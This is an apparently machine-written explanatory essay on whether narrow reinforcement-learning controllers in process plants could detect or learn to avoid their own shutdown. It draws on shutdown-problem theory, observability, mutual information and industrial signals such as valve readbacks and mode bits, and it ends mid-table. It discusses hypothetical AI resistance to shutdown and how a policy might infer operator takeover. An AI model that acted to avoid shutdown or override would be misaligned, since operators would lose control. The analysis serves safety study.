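# Whether narrow plant-control policies can perceive or represent their own shutdown

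## What a plant controller sees and the ways it can be stopped

Refineries, gas plants and chemical works run under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and controllers move valves and pumps to hold those quantities where engineers want them. Most controllers follow formulas that engineers chose and tuned. A few now follow a rule that a computer learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error usually run in a simulator. These learned controllers are narrow. Each one serves a single plant or unit, maps numerical readings to control moves and takes no language input.

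Researchers in AI safety have long argued that a system with a goal may have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Their arguments mostly concern agents with broad knowledge of the world, whereas a narrow controller may receive only a dozen numbers as input. It is not obvious whether such a controller can learn anything about an operator who switches it off, overrides it or replaces it, or which signals in a plant simulator would make those events affect its decisions. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether a narrow plant controller avoids its own shutdown, so the argument has to rely on theory, related experiments and constructed examples.

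### The layers of plant control

The lowest layer is the regulatory loop, which has one measured plant quantity (a process variable, such as temperature or flow), one target value for it (the setpoint) and one valve or drive that can shift it. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the layer's task as keeping critical process variables at their setpoints. Most loops use an old design, the PID controller, a formula that adds up three corrections: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far, and one to the error's rate of change.

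The supervisory layer picks the setpoints. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an optimising program waits until the plant has settled, re-estimates the disturbances acting on it, solves for the cheapest operating point and passes that down as a setpoint. When disturbances arrive faster than the plant settles, the waiting costs money. This delay is one of the problems engineers have tried to solve with learned policies.

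Operators watch over both layers. From a console they can change a setpoint, or switch a single loop from automatic to manual and position its valve themselves.

The protective system is separate, with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. It compares a few critical readings with fixed limits and stops the unit if any reading crosses its limit, whatever the controller or the operator is commanding. Engineers call the individual rules interlocks and the stop a trip. The system diagram in Yokogawa's *CENTUM VP*, a brochure for the Japanese automation company's main control system, shows this separation in the hardware, with different boxes for operator stations, field control stations and safety control stations.

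A learned policy can work at the regulatory or the supervisory layer, and vendors differ on how close to the valves it should be. ABB keeps AI-based decision support in a separate digital environment, where it cannot affect the control layer, according to Automation World's *ABB Launches Automation Extended to Modernize Legacy DCS*. By contrast, Yokogawa includes AI functions as standard in the CENTUM release that went on sale on 19 November 2026, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote and no human read before publication, gives the most specific description of where the policy runs. The learned controller is reportedly in a block inside the field control station, the same computer that executes the ordinary loops, and the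 operator follows it from the usual console like a PID loop. If that is right, an operator could probably take the policy out of service much as with any other loop, by changing its mode on a screen.

### A heated tank

In a constructed example, cold liquid flows into a tank, steam in a coil heats it, and warm liquid flows out. Once a minute, a learned policy reads the tank's temperature and sets the steam valve somewhere between shut (0) and fully open (1). The target is 70 °C. An operator can switch the valve to manual, and the valve then stays where the operator sets it, whatever the policy computes. A separate protective system, with its own thermometer and valve, cuts off the steam at 90 °C.

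The *policy* is the rule that turns readings into valve moves. Its *observation* is the set of signals that engineers have wired to its input, and each signal is an observation channel. This tank has one channel, the temperature reading. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the tank temperature, the temperature of the incoming liquid, the steam pressure, the scale on the coil and the position of the operator's switch. All of these except the tank temperature are *hidden state*. A problem with hidden state is *partially observable*, so two situations that call for different valve moves can produce the same reading.

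A policy can use past readings as well as the current one. Bloor and colleagues review a polymerisation reactor controller by Ma and colleagues that took past data as input to cope with delays in the process. They also review work by Petsagkourakis and colleagues with recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. If the tank policy had the last thirty temperatures and valve commands as input, it could detect a drop in steam pressure even without a pressure reading, because the same valve opening would now warm the tank more slowly.

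The *reward* is a number that the training program computes after every step. For the tank it might be minus the squared distance from 70 °C, less a small charge for steam. (Bloor and colleagues follow the control engineer's habit and write a cost to minimise; only the sign differs.) An *episode* is one simulated run from a starting condition to an end, say 24 hours or the first trip. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward, and many algorithms *discount* that total, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes:

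$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With one-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward an hour away gets a little over half the weight of an immediate one, and a reward eight hours away gets less than 1%. A stop planned for tomorrow would hardly change the sum, even if the policy received the plan as an input.

Reward and observation are separate things, and the reward can depend on a quantity that the policy never receives. The simulated reactor of Zhuo and colleagues, a close published relative of the heated tank, works this way. The simulation advances in steps of ten seconds. The policy receives two temperatures, one from the reactor and one from its cooling jacket, and puts out a valve opening $u$ between 0 and 1. The core of the reward is

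$$r = -u^2 - 10^6\,(C - C_{\text{ref}})^2,$$

where $C$ is the concentration of the reactant and $C_{\text{ref}}$ its desired value. Concentration is hard to measure in real time, so Zhuo and colleagues left it out of the observation. The simulator computes it all the same, and training could therefore push the policy towards the right concentration by way of two temperatures. They also multiplied the reward by a weight that climbs from 0 at the start of an episode to 1 at its end, and that has reached only about 8% at the halfway point, although the policy has no clock. The trained policy averaged a reward of −0.84, against −3.23 for conventional setpoint optimisation. So a policy can adapt to something it does not measure, provided that what it does measure varies along with it.

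### Learned controllers at the Fadhili gas plant

Narrow controllers already run real units. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that it had commissioned several at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control acid gas removal. In this process, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas, and steam then drives them back out so the plant can reuse the solution. Too little amine or steam leaves the gas dirty, and too much wastes energy.

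The algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a related method and helps explain the name. "Factorial" refers to splitting up the set of possible actions so that the algorithm doesn't have to try every combination of valve positions. A kernel method estimates the value of a new plant state from similar states already sampled. Dynamic policy programming is an update rule that keeps learning stable when samples are few. Yokogawa calls the finished controllers "AI agents", though they are not built on language models. A Yokogawa architect quoted in Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* described generative AI as "not yet for closed-loop control".

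Yokogawa first built a digital twin, a simulator of that particular plant, and trained and evaluated the agents in it. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press account, adds that engineers exposed the simulated agents to a wide range of disturbances and checked how they behaved near operating limits. The agents then took over the live unit in three phases, one section after another, until they controlled its core process. Yokogawa connected them to the plant's existing CENTUM VP system to use its safety functions, and Engineer Live reports that the interlocks stayed intact. The protective system at Fadhili can therefore stop the unit no matter what the agents command.

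This follows the company's general procedure. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, the algorithm needs about 30 learning trials on the simulator. Engineers then test the result against historical and live plant data, and the plant's technical team checks its connections to the safety and alarm systems. Where no simulator exists, Yokogawa can generate one from data. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) shows a life cycle that begins with two years of process history. Whether and how such a simulator represents stops will depend on what the engineers leave in that history.

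Yokogawa reports using 10% to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less power, with a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. These are the companies' own initial figures, announced while the deployment was still under evaluation. The trade press repeats them without independent measurements.

Neither the announcement nor the trade coverage lists the signals that the agents receive, which is the information that matters most for shutdown. The closest statement is about an earlier trial of FKDPP at a Japanese plant of the chemical company JSR, where the algorithm ran two valves of a butadiene distillation column for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa said its task was to maintain the liquid level and product quality while making the most of waste heat. A developer quoted in Indian Chemical News' *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* said that the algorithm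 had to refer to "a large number of sensors and control valves". That could mean that the inputs included measured valve positions, or only that the problem involved many valves. It doesn't establish whether the policy received any signal for manual or automatic mode.

### Five events that people call shutdown

A controller can only be stopped if it is acting. Control Global reports that at a Japanese brewery, FKDPP computed a fermentation schedule in simulation and the brewmaster then set the temperatures by hand, which cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. No policy was operating the controls during fermentation, so there was none to switch off. At Fadhili and in the heated tank, a policy does operate the controls, and "shutdown" can mean five different events.

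| Event | What happens to the tank | What happens to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plant trip | The steam stops and the tank cools | It may go on computing moves, without effect |
| Override of one action | It runs on | One move fails to reach the valve; the next may get through |
| Switch to manual | It runs on under the operator | No move reaches the valve until the operator switches back |
| Scheduled stop | Operators cool and drain it on a planned date | It halts, and the same policy resumes afterwards |
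| Replacement | It runs on under another controller | It never acts again |

A plant trip can leave the controller running. Suppose the protective system cuts off the steam when the tank reaches 90 °C. Once the temperature falls below 70 °C, the policy opens its valve wider, as it would for any cold tank, but no steam flows because the supply is shut off. When the supply returns, steam surges into the tank unless the engineers have arranged to hold the policy's output during a trip.

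Overrides are often small. An engineer might cap the valve at 0.6 on mornings when the boiler is short of steam. If the policy then outputs 0.8, the valve goes to 0.6, and a minute later the policy outputs a new value. Switching to manual is the plainest case of *controller shutdown*, in which the policy stops acting on the plant, though the plant itself may keep running. The tank behaves the same whether or not the software keeps calculating in the background. Operators usually switch to manual for routine reasons, such as a valve test, a suspect thermometer, or wanting to see what the tank does.

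The JSR column offers some evidence on scheduled stops. When ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's elastomers business, formally adopted the controller, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the field test had confirmed the model could be "applied as is" after regular maintenance and repair. This is a finding about robustness, since a cleaned and repaired column behaves a little differently from a worn one. It also means that the stop did not change the policy. A policy without memory would treat the readings before and after a month's maintenance no differently than if they were taken a minute apart.

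The line between replacing a controller and updating it is not sharp. Zhuo and colleagues trained their policy on a simulated reactor of 7.08 cubic metres and then let it keep learning in one of 6.90 cubic metres, so its parameters changed while it stayed in service. Engineers would call that fine-tuning, and enough of it leaves as little of the original policy as a replacement would. For a controller, the important difference is whether rewards earned after the change still count toward the total that training increases. They usually do under fine-tuning, but after a replacement, the new controller's rewards don't enter the old one's training unless somebody has built the simulator that way.

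### Why avoiding trips proves little

Of the five events, the trip is the one that a controller most visibly avoids, and avoiding it is usually part of the job. Bloor and colleagues write the requirement into the definition of the control problem as a constraint,

$$\mathbb{P}[x_t \in \mathbb{X}_t] \ge 1 - \delta_t,$$

which says that the plant's state $x_t$ must stay inside an allowed region $\mathbb{X}_t$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta_t$. One of their examples is keeping a temperature below a critical value. A tank policy that shuts the steam valve at 85 °C is meeting its specification. It would shut the valve just the same if the operator were about to retire it.

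The ordinary explanation for the fall in manual interventions at Fadhili is that operators step in when a process drifts, and this one drifts less. Out of context, this too could be misread as a system resisting oversight. Supporting that claim would require knowing whether interventions affected the agents' reward, and the companies have not described the reward for Fadhili.

Good evidence has to come from cases in which the controller is stopped but the plant keeps running safely. Suppose a tank is steady at 70 °C, and an operator is about to switch to manual control and will hold the temperature perfectly well. The switch would end the policy's control of the valve without endangering the tank. If the policy then did something that made the switch less likely, protecting the tank would not explain it. Training runs seldom contain such cases. In many simulators a trip ends the episode,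 so the plant and the policy's rewards stop at the same instant, and the resulting behaviour cannot show which of the two the policy was trained to avoid.

### Sensed, represented, acted on

Whether a narrow controller can perceive its own shutdown depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Shutdown is *sensed* if some observation channel changes when the operator throws the switch, either because an engineer has wired the switch to the policy's input or because the temperature behaves differently under manual control.

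In the sense relevant to control, a policy represents its shutdown if it has an internal state that tracks the shutdown and helps select its actions. An engineer can wire the switch to the tank policy and find after training that the policy gives the signal no weight, in which case the policy receives the signal but does not represent the shutdown.

Another question is whether a shutdown signal changes what the policy does. A signal is decision-relevant if its value alters the best action. Steam pressure is decision-relevant for the tank because low pressure calls for a wider valve opening, while the name of the operator on shift normally is not. A policy may also learn to behave differently around shutdowns without any signal of them, if training happened to reward actions that made shutdowns rarer.

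## The view that process data contain nothing about the controller's shutdown

The simplest reason to doubt that a narrow controller could avoid its own shutdown is that its inputs describe the plant. The heated tank's policy reads one temperature a minute, and a manager's decision to retire the policy on Friday doesn't change that temperature. If the readings don't depend on the decision at all, no amount of training or computing power will produce a policy that can detect the decision from them.

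Nobody appears to have made this argument in print about plant controllers, though its parts come from information theory, control theory and the literature on AI shutdown. The nearest published claim is about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) uses the term "strategic awareness" for planning systems whose models of the world could be used to answer questions such as what would happen if they tried to stop humans from turning them off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, but admits to not having investigated them. A tank policy would presumably also lack it, but because its model is too narrow, which a broader model could remedy. According to the information argument, the data themselves contain nothing about the shutdown,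 so a better model would not help.

*The Off-Switch Game*, a paper on whether AI systems have an incentive to let humans switch them off, reports the different claim that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The usual reply is that staying on is useful for many other goals. That dispute is about motive, whereas the information argument would apply even to a controller whose engineers had given it a large reward for staying in service.

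### The argument from independence

Let $S$ be 1 if somebody will take the tank policy out of service within the next 24 hours, and 0 otherwise. Let $O_{1:t}$ stand for all the temperatures the policy has read up to minute $t$, and $A_{1:t-1}$ for the valve commands it has issued so far. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Fatemi, Setoodeh and Haykin (2014), in *Improving Observability of Stochastic Complex Networks*, give the definition as

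$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $H(X)$, the entropy, is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after learning $Y$. The difference $H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$ is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are statistically independent.

Suppose that a coin toss each midnight decides whether a simulator will retire the policy at the following midnight. The uncertainty about $S$ is one bit. If the temperatures are the same either way, a full day of readings doesn't reduce that uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero. Now suppose that the steam pressure drops on nine in ten of the days that end in retirement, and on one in ten of the others. A policy that could detect the drop from its readings could predict the outcome correctly nine times in ten, and the mutual information would be about 0.53 bits.

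The argument begins by assuming that the readings add nothing to what the policy's own commands already reveal about the stop:

$$I(S;\, O_{1:t} \mid A_{1:t-1}) = 0.$$

The condition includes the commands because they affect the readings. For example, the tank warms after the policy opens the valve, and that warming gives no information about the operator.

The commands must also carry no information about $S$, so that $I(S; A_{1:t-1}) = 0$. If managers retired controllers that used too much steam, the stop would depend on the commands. Because the commands depend on the readings, a function of the readings could then predict the stop even though the formula above still held. When both conditions hold, the readings and commands together carry no information about $S$.

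Whatever the policy computes, call it $M_t$, is a function of those readings and commands, perhaps with some random numbers mixed in that have nothing to do with the stop. Processing data cannot add information about something outside the data, a result known as the data-processing inequality:

$$I(S; M_t) \le I(S;\, O_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}) = 0.$$

So no internal state of the policy tracks the coming stop, and a state must track the stop to represent it. The next valve command depends on $M_t$, so it too has the same distribution whether or not a stop is coming. This holds for any network size and training algorithm.

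The result applies only to particular stops, so a policy could still adapt to how often stops happen on average. If a simulator retires the policy on one day in fifty, training can fit the policy's behaviour to that rate. The policy would then make the same allowance for a stop every day, including the day before an actual stop.

### A decision made in an office

Suppose a manager signs an order on Monday to replace the tank policy on Friday, because a software licence is about to expire. The order changes neither the incoming liquid nor the steam pressure nor the scale on the coil. For any given sequence of valve commands, every sequence of temperatures is exactly as likely with the order as without it:

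$$P(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t-1}, S=1) = P(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t-1}, S=0).$$

The readings on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday therefore contain no trace of the order. Readings also do not show that an operator intends to switch the valve to manual after lunch. The policy cannot detect such plans until someone acts on them.

Whether process data can predict the shutdown order depends on why the manager signed it. A licence date has no connection with the tank, but if the manager signed because the temperature had been drifting for a month, the drift is in the readings and predicts the order. Poor performance is presumably a common reason for replacing a controller. The independence argument is strongest for decisions about budgets, licences and staffing.

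After the operator throws the shutdown switch, the temperature may stop responding to the policy's commands. A policy that still receives readings could detect this, but if an engineer disconnects its input at the same moment, it gets no later readings. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. The paper studies AIXI, an idealised mathematical learner that can learn any computable environment, although no computer could run it in full. AIXI revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Only its own death could be evidence for a dangerous environment over an otherwise identical safe one, and it can't revise its probabilities after death. Each step it survives therefore raises the probability it assigns to the safe environment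 relative to the dangerous one.

Suppose a controller faces a 1% chance of permanent removal every day, and a Bayesian learner inside it starts with even odds between that risk and no risk. After surviving a year, the learner would give the true hypothesis a probability of about 2.5%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it actually follows, tends to zero whatever the real chance is. It may still assign a high probability to death on paths it has never tried. The theorem covers only permanent endings, so it doesn't apply to an hour-long switch to manual control. For permanent replacement, it suggests that even a learner far more capable than any plant controller would do no better without a warning signal.

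### Observability

Control engineers have their own theory of what measurements can reveal. A system is observable if its state can be inferred from its outputs, directly or indirectly. Chen, in *Controllable and Observable Subspaces*, gives a system with two states, only one of which a sensor measures:

$$x_1(k+1) = x_1(k) + u(k), \qquad x_2(k+1) = x_1(k) + x_2(k), \qquad y(k) = x_1(k).$$

In the tank example, let $x_1$ be the temperature error in degrees, $u$ the effect of a valve move, $y$ the thermometer reading, and $x_2$ a running total of the errors that a manager keeps in a spreadsheet. Suppose the system starts twice with an error of 1 and no valve moves, once with a total of 0 and once with a total of 50. The thermometer reads 1, 1, 1 in both runs, while the totals go 0, 1, 2 and 50, 51, 52. The total never affects the temperature, so no one can tell the two runs apart from the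 readings.

There is a standard test for this. Write the system in matrix form, with $A$ describing how the states evolve and $C$ describing what the sensor measures, and stack $C$ on top of $CA$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Recovering two states requires two independent rows, and here the rows are identical. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, includes a theorem that if $n$ time steps cannot reveal a starting state in a linear system with $n$ states, no number of steps can. A year of readings from this tank therefore gives no more information about the opening total than two minutes of readings.

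Steam pressure behaves differently because it acts on the tank. Suppose $x_2$ is now a constant deviation in steam pressure that adds $0.1\,x_2$ to the temperature at each step. The second row of the matrix becomes $[1 \;\; 0.1]$, the rows are independent, and two readings are enough to calculate the pressure:

$$x_2 = 10\,[\,y(1) - y(0) - u(0)\,].$$

The thermometer would be noisy in practice and the estimate rough, but noise is a separate problem from unobservability. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) compares a vehicle that has an imperfect speedometer, whose speed is observable within some margin of error, with one that has no motion sensor, whose speed cannot be inferred at all. A better thermometer would improve the estimate of steam pressure but would still give no information about the spreadsheet.

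MIT's *State-Space Systems* (2010), a set of lecture notes, adds a second state to a one-state model so that the sensor never picks it up. The two models respond identically to every input, and according to the notes, 99 extra states would have made no difference either. An engineer could likewise add a management office, with rosters and retirement orders, to a plant's digital twin. The policy would receive the same readings as before, as long as the office never affected the plant.

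Unobservability in this linear sense is a weaker condition than independence. In Chen's system, the readings leave the opening total unknown but show how much it has grown since. If every spreadsheet started at zero and the manager retired any controller whose total reached 60, a policy with a full record of its readings could calculate the total and predict its retirement date. Definitions based on mutual information address this by taking into account what is uncertain at the start. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) describes one under which a system is observable only if its outputs eventually carry some information about every uncertain feature of the starting state. Whether a retirement order is on file is one such feature, and the thermometer readings carry no information about it, so the tank would be unobservable even if they revealed everything else.

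### Nothing carried over from earlier interruptions

Past stops can help to predict future ones. If operators took the tank policy out of service every thirty days, a controller that kept count could anticipate the next occasion, but only if something in it survived from one interruption to the next. A tank policy without memory has nothing of the kind. It is simply a function from observations to actions, the form that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives for policies in general:

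$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which engineers usually freeze before putting the policy into service. A reading of 68 °C produces the same valve opening after a hundred interruptions as it did before any of them.

Giving the policy a short memory changes little. If its input is the last thirty minutes of temperatures and commands, then half an hour after it resumes control, that input contains nothing from the interruption. A recurrent network could retain a trace for longer, unless engineers reset its internal state each time the loop returns to automatic.

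Simulated episodes have a similar effect. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent that loses an Atari game plays the same game again, as if it had been carried back to the start. After a trip in a tank simulator, the next episode likewise starts with a fresh tank and no sign in the readings that the previous run ended badly. Training can still change the weights between episodes, so a policy may acquire habits from stops without ever detecting one.

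### An action that can affect the interruption

Suppose that a controller did somehow receive advance notice. It would also need a way to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, compare a policy that keeps a system operating with one that accepts interruption. Let $V$ be the expected value of what follows under each policy, given the history so far and a model of the environment. The system's objective then favours continuing if

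$$V(\text{continue}) > V(\text{accept interruption}).$$

Sienicki and Sienicki add that this preference does not establish that the system would resist shutdown, because it would also need actions that can affect the interruption.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) critically examines a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that expresses that condition in terms of probabilities. In the model, an agent faces a shutdown button that someone will press with probability $g$ if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower the probability to $f$ by trying to prevent the press, or raise it to $h$ by pressing the button itself. Under several assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will reliably choose to prevent the press.

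The result depends on $f$ being smaller than $g$. Let $p_a$ be the probability of a stop if the agent takes action $a$, and let $V_{\text{on}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ be the expected values of staying on and of being stopped. Setting aside anything else the actions do, the advantage of action $a$ over action $b$ is

$$(p_b - p_a)(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}).$$

If both actions give the same probability of a stop, the first bracket is zero, so the advantage is also zero, no matter how much better it would be to stay on.

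The tank policy can set a steam valve between 0 and 1, and no valve position will cancel a manager's order to shut the policy down. Many formal models of shutdown give the agent more options. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), for instance, the agent has an action that disables its off-switch. Results about when an agent would use that action don't apply to a policy that has no equivalent.

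However, valve moves can affect some interruptions. In a hypothetical case, an operator takes over whenever the tank's temperature is more than five degrees from its target of 70 °C. The policy can make a takeover less likely by holding the temperature near the target, which is also what its engineers want. The action condition therefore rules out resistance to the manager's order, but not behaviour that reduces takeovers of this kind.

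### What the argument assumes

The full claim is that a narrow controller neither detects its shutdown nor learns to behave differently because of it. That claim depends on three premises:

- **No correlated signal.** Nothing in the policy's input varies with the stop. A mode signal or a valve readback could break this premise, and so could an operator's habit of lowering the setpoint before switching to manual.
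- **No memory.** Nothing inside the policy survives from one interruption to the next.
- **No training on interruptions.** Stops during training never affected the rewards from which the policy learned.

If "input" covers everything the policy has ever read, the first premise alone is enough to support the claim that a coming stop is undetectable. Memory matters when earlier stops help predict later ones. The premise about training concerns behaviour, since a policy could learn to avoid conditions in which stops are frequent without having any information about a particular stop.

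The first premise has to be checked plant by plant, and the public accounts of Fadhili don't list the agents' inputs. Engineers with access to the logs could train a separate program to predict, from the policy's recorded inputs and commands alone, whether a stop will follow within the hour. They could then test it on records not used in training. If its predictions were reliably more accurate than guesses based only on the average stop rate, that would show the premise is false at that plant. Otherwise, the premise may be true, or the program may have missed a pattern.

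## The view that process data carry traces of operators and switches

The independence argument fails for any policy with even one input that varies with a stop, and plants have many such signals. Engineers installed most of them because a conventional controller behaves badly after an override unless it receives some record of it. A learned policy that takes over an existing loop could receive the same signals. Support for this view comes mainly from equipment manuals and control textbooks, which show that the signals exist but not that any particular learned policy receives them.

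### Tracking signals

Suppose an ordinary PID loop runs the heated tank. An operator switches it to manual and holds the steam valve at 0.3, and the tank settles at 65 °C, five degrees below target. If the PID formula keeps running in the background, its integral term continues to accumulate the error, which engineers call integrator windup. At a rate of 0.002 per degree per minute, this adds 0.6 to the computed valve position in an hour. When the operator returns the loop to automatic, the valve jumps open and the tank overheats.

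The usual cure is to feed the valve's actual position back to the controller and use it to correct the integral term $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K}{T_i}\,e + \frac{1}{T_t}\,(u - v).$$

Here $e$ is the error, $v$ is the valve position that the controller computes, and $u$ is the actual position. The ratio $K/T_i$ is the rate at which error accumulates, 0.002 in this example, and $T_t$ determines how quickly the correction acts. With a $T_t$ of five minutes, the computed position settles just 0.05 above the operator's, so the valve barely moves when the loop returns to automatic. This is called bumpless transfer. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a built-in version that recalculates the integral term during manual control so that the controller's output follows the operator's value.

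The difference $u - v$ is close to zero while the controller's commands reach the valve. It moves away from zero when an operator holds the valve somewhere else or the valve reaches the end of its travel. Conventional controllers have therefore long used a number that indicates whether their commands are taking effect.

MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* simulates an operator takeover with and without feeding the plant's actual input back to the controller. The example uses model predictive control, in which a controller chooses its moves by predicting the plant's behaviour with a model. The controller runs the plant for 90 time units, an operator takes over until time 180, and the controller then resumes. With the feedback, the controller's estimate of the plant's state stays accurate, and the plant returns smoothly to its target. Without it, the controller's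 calculations treat its own output as the plant's input. That output climbs to its limit during the manual period, the state estimates become inaccurate, and the return to automatic control causes a large bump.

Tracking can also hide an override. In the run with feedback, the controller block copies the operator's value to its own output while the plant is in manual. If a policy received this output as its "last command", the command would match the valve exactly. To detect the takeover from a mismatch, the policy would need the value its own network had computed. Engineers may also handle the tracking in software around the network, so that the policy never receives the signal as an observation.

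### Valve position and mode

A readback lets a controller compare the valve position it requested with the valve's actual position. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for a digital network that connects plant instruments, describes the function block (a small standard program) that passes commands to a valve. The block's readback is the valve's "measured or implied" position. If the valve has no position sensor, the block copies its own output into the readback.

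Even a readback copied from the block's output can show that an operator has intervened. In manual mode the operator sets that output directly, so the copy shows the operator's value, which may differ from the one the policy requested. A stuck valve leaves no trace in the copy because the block's output still matches the request, so only a measured readback can reflect both the operator's changes and a stuck valve.

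A mode signal is more direct evidence. In Rosemount's block, a person sets the output in manual mode, the block follows a locally entered setpoint in automatic mode, and a host computer supplies the setpoint in remote-cascade mode. If a learned policy ran on the host computer, a single reading of any mode other than remote cascade would show that its commands were not reaching the valve, with no need to infer this from temperatures or positions. NI's *Foundation Fieldbus operational modes* explains that each block has separate fields for its target mode, which somebody has requested, and its actual mode, which is in effect.

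### Heartbeats, setpoints and routines

When a separate computer controls a device, engineers often have it send a heartbeat, a value that changes at regular intervals. A watchdog timer on the device starts a fail-safe action if the changes stop. HMS Networks' *Industrial Automation Tech Note 35* describes a module that takes control of its outputs when the heartbeat stops and keeps control until an operator toggles a reset bit. *Parameter description*, from a valve positioner's manual, lists a similar setting that determines what a valve block does when its link to the host times out.

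A heartbeat gives the plant information about the controller. The reset bit would be more useful as an input to the policy because a person has to change it, although it marks the end of an interruption.

Setpoints can also reveal a takeover. By default, Rosemount's valve block makes its setpoint follow the valve's position while the block is in manual, and many PID controllers have a similar option that makes the setpoint follow the process variable. On the heated tank, a setpoint that had stayed at 70 °C for days would start to follow the thermometer, changing from 68.4 to 68.6 to 68.5 °C. A policy with the setpoint and the temperature as inputs could learn that they match this closely only under manual control.

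Routines are a weaker source of information, but some of them precede the stop. An engineer quoted in Control's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators keep a safety cushion between the process and its limits, and that its size depends on their knowledge and experience. If so, readings might change slightly when one crew replaces another. If one crew also used manual control more often, that change would help to predict takeovers. This rests on one engineer's observation, without measurements. The general idea that a network can learn a plant's timetable has better support. *Neural net based disturbance predictor for model predictive control*, a US patent, describes training a network to predict recurring events, such as the rise in the power a grinder needs each time a new ore car arrives.

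Planned maintenance may leave a clearer trace. In a constructed example, operators of the heated tank halve its feed on the day before 80% of planned stops and on 5% of other days. If 2% of days are followed by a planned stop, observing a feed cut raises the probability of a stop the next day to about 25%. The policy might detect the cut without a flow meter, because the same valve opening warms the tank more when there is less cold liquid to heat. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often load reductions precede stops at real plants, so the size of this effect is unknown.

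### Inferring manual control from the valve

Now suppose that the tank policy receives a measured readback as well as the temperature, but no mode signal. Call it a mismatch when the readback differs from the policy's last command by more than 0.05. The following figures are constructed. The loop is in manual 1% of the time. Under manual control a mismatch is 90% likely, since the operator sometimes happens to hold the valve near the position that the policy chose. Otherwise it is 2% likely, because the valve may still be moving when the reading arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability of manual control after one mismatch is

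$$P(\text{manual} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31.$$

After a single mismatch, the loop is still more likely to be in automatic than not. It is in automatic most of the time, so even rare glitches in that mode account for many of the mismatches.

Each mismatch multiplies the odds of manual control by 0.90/0.02, or 45. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 45 to 99 after the first mismatch and reach 2,025 to 99 after the second, a probability of 95%. This assumes that the mismatches are independent once the mode is known, but two readings a minute apart may not be. If a slow valve caused the first mismatch, it could easily cause the second. In the extreme case where the second reading just repeats the first, the probability stays at 31%.

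A policy without a readback could still make a rough inference from the temperature about whether the valve is obeying it. Process engineers already do something similar with soft sensors, models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from easily measured ones. In *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) judge that machine learning has spread further in soft sensing than in any other area of the process industries. In the tank, if the policy commands the valve to open by 0.1 and the temperature doesn't rise over the next few minutes, the command probably had no effect. This test works only when the policy changes its command. While the tank sits at 70 °C and the operator holds the valve where the policy would have left it, manual and automatic control produce the same temperatures.

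### An operator or a stuck valve

The calculation so far has considered one explanation for a disobedient valve. Valves also stick. Suppose that the valve is stuck 1% of the time, that a stuck valve makes a mismatch 90% likely, and that the two conditions never occur together. After $n$ independent mismatches,

$$P(\text{manual} \mid n) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90^n}{0.01 \times 0.90^n + 0.01 \times 0.90^n + 0.98 \times 0.02^n}.$$

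The first two terms of the denominator are identical, and each equals the numerator, so the result is always below one half.

| Mismatches | Manual, ignoring stuck valves | Manual, allowing for stuck valves | Command has no effect, for either reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
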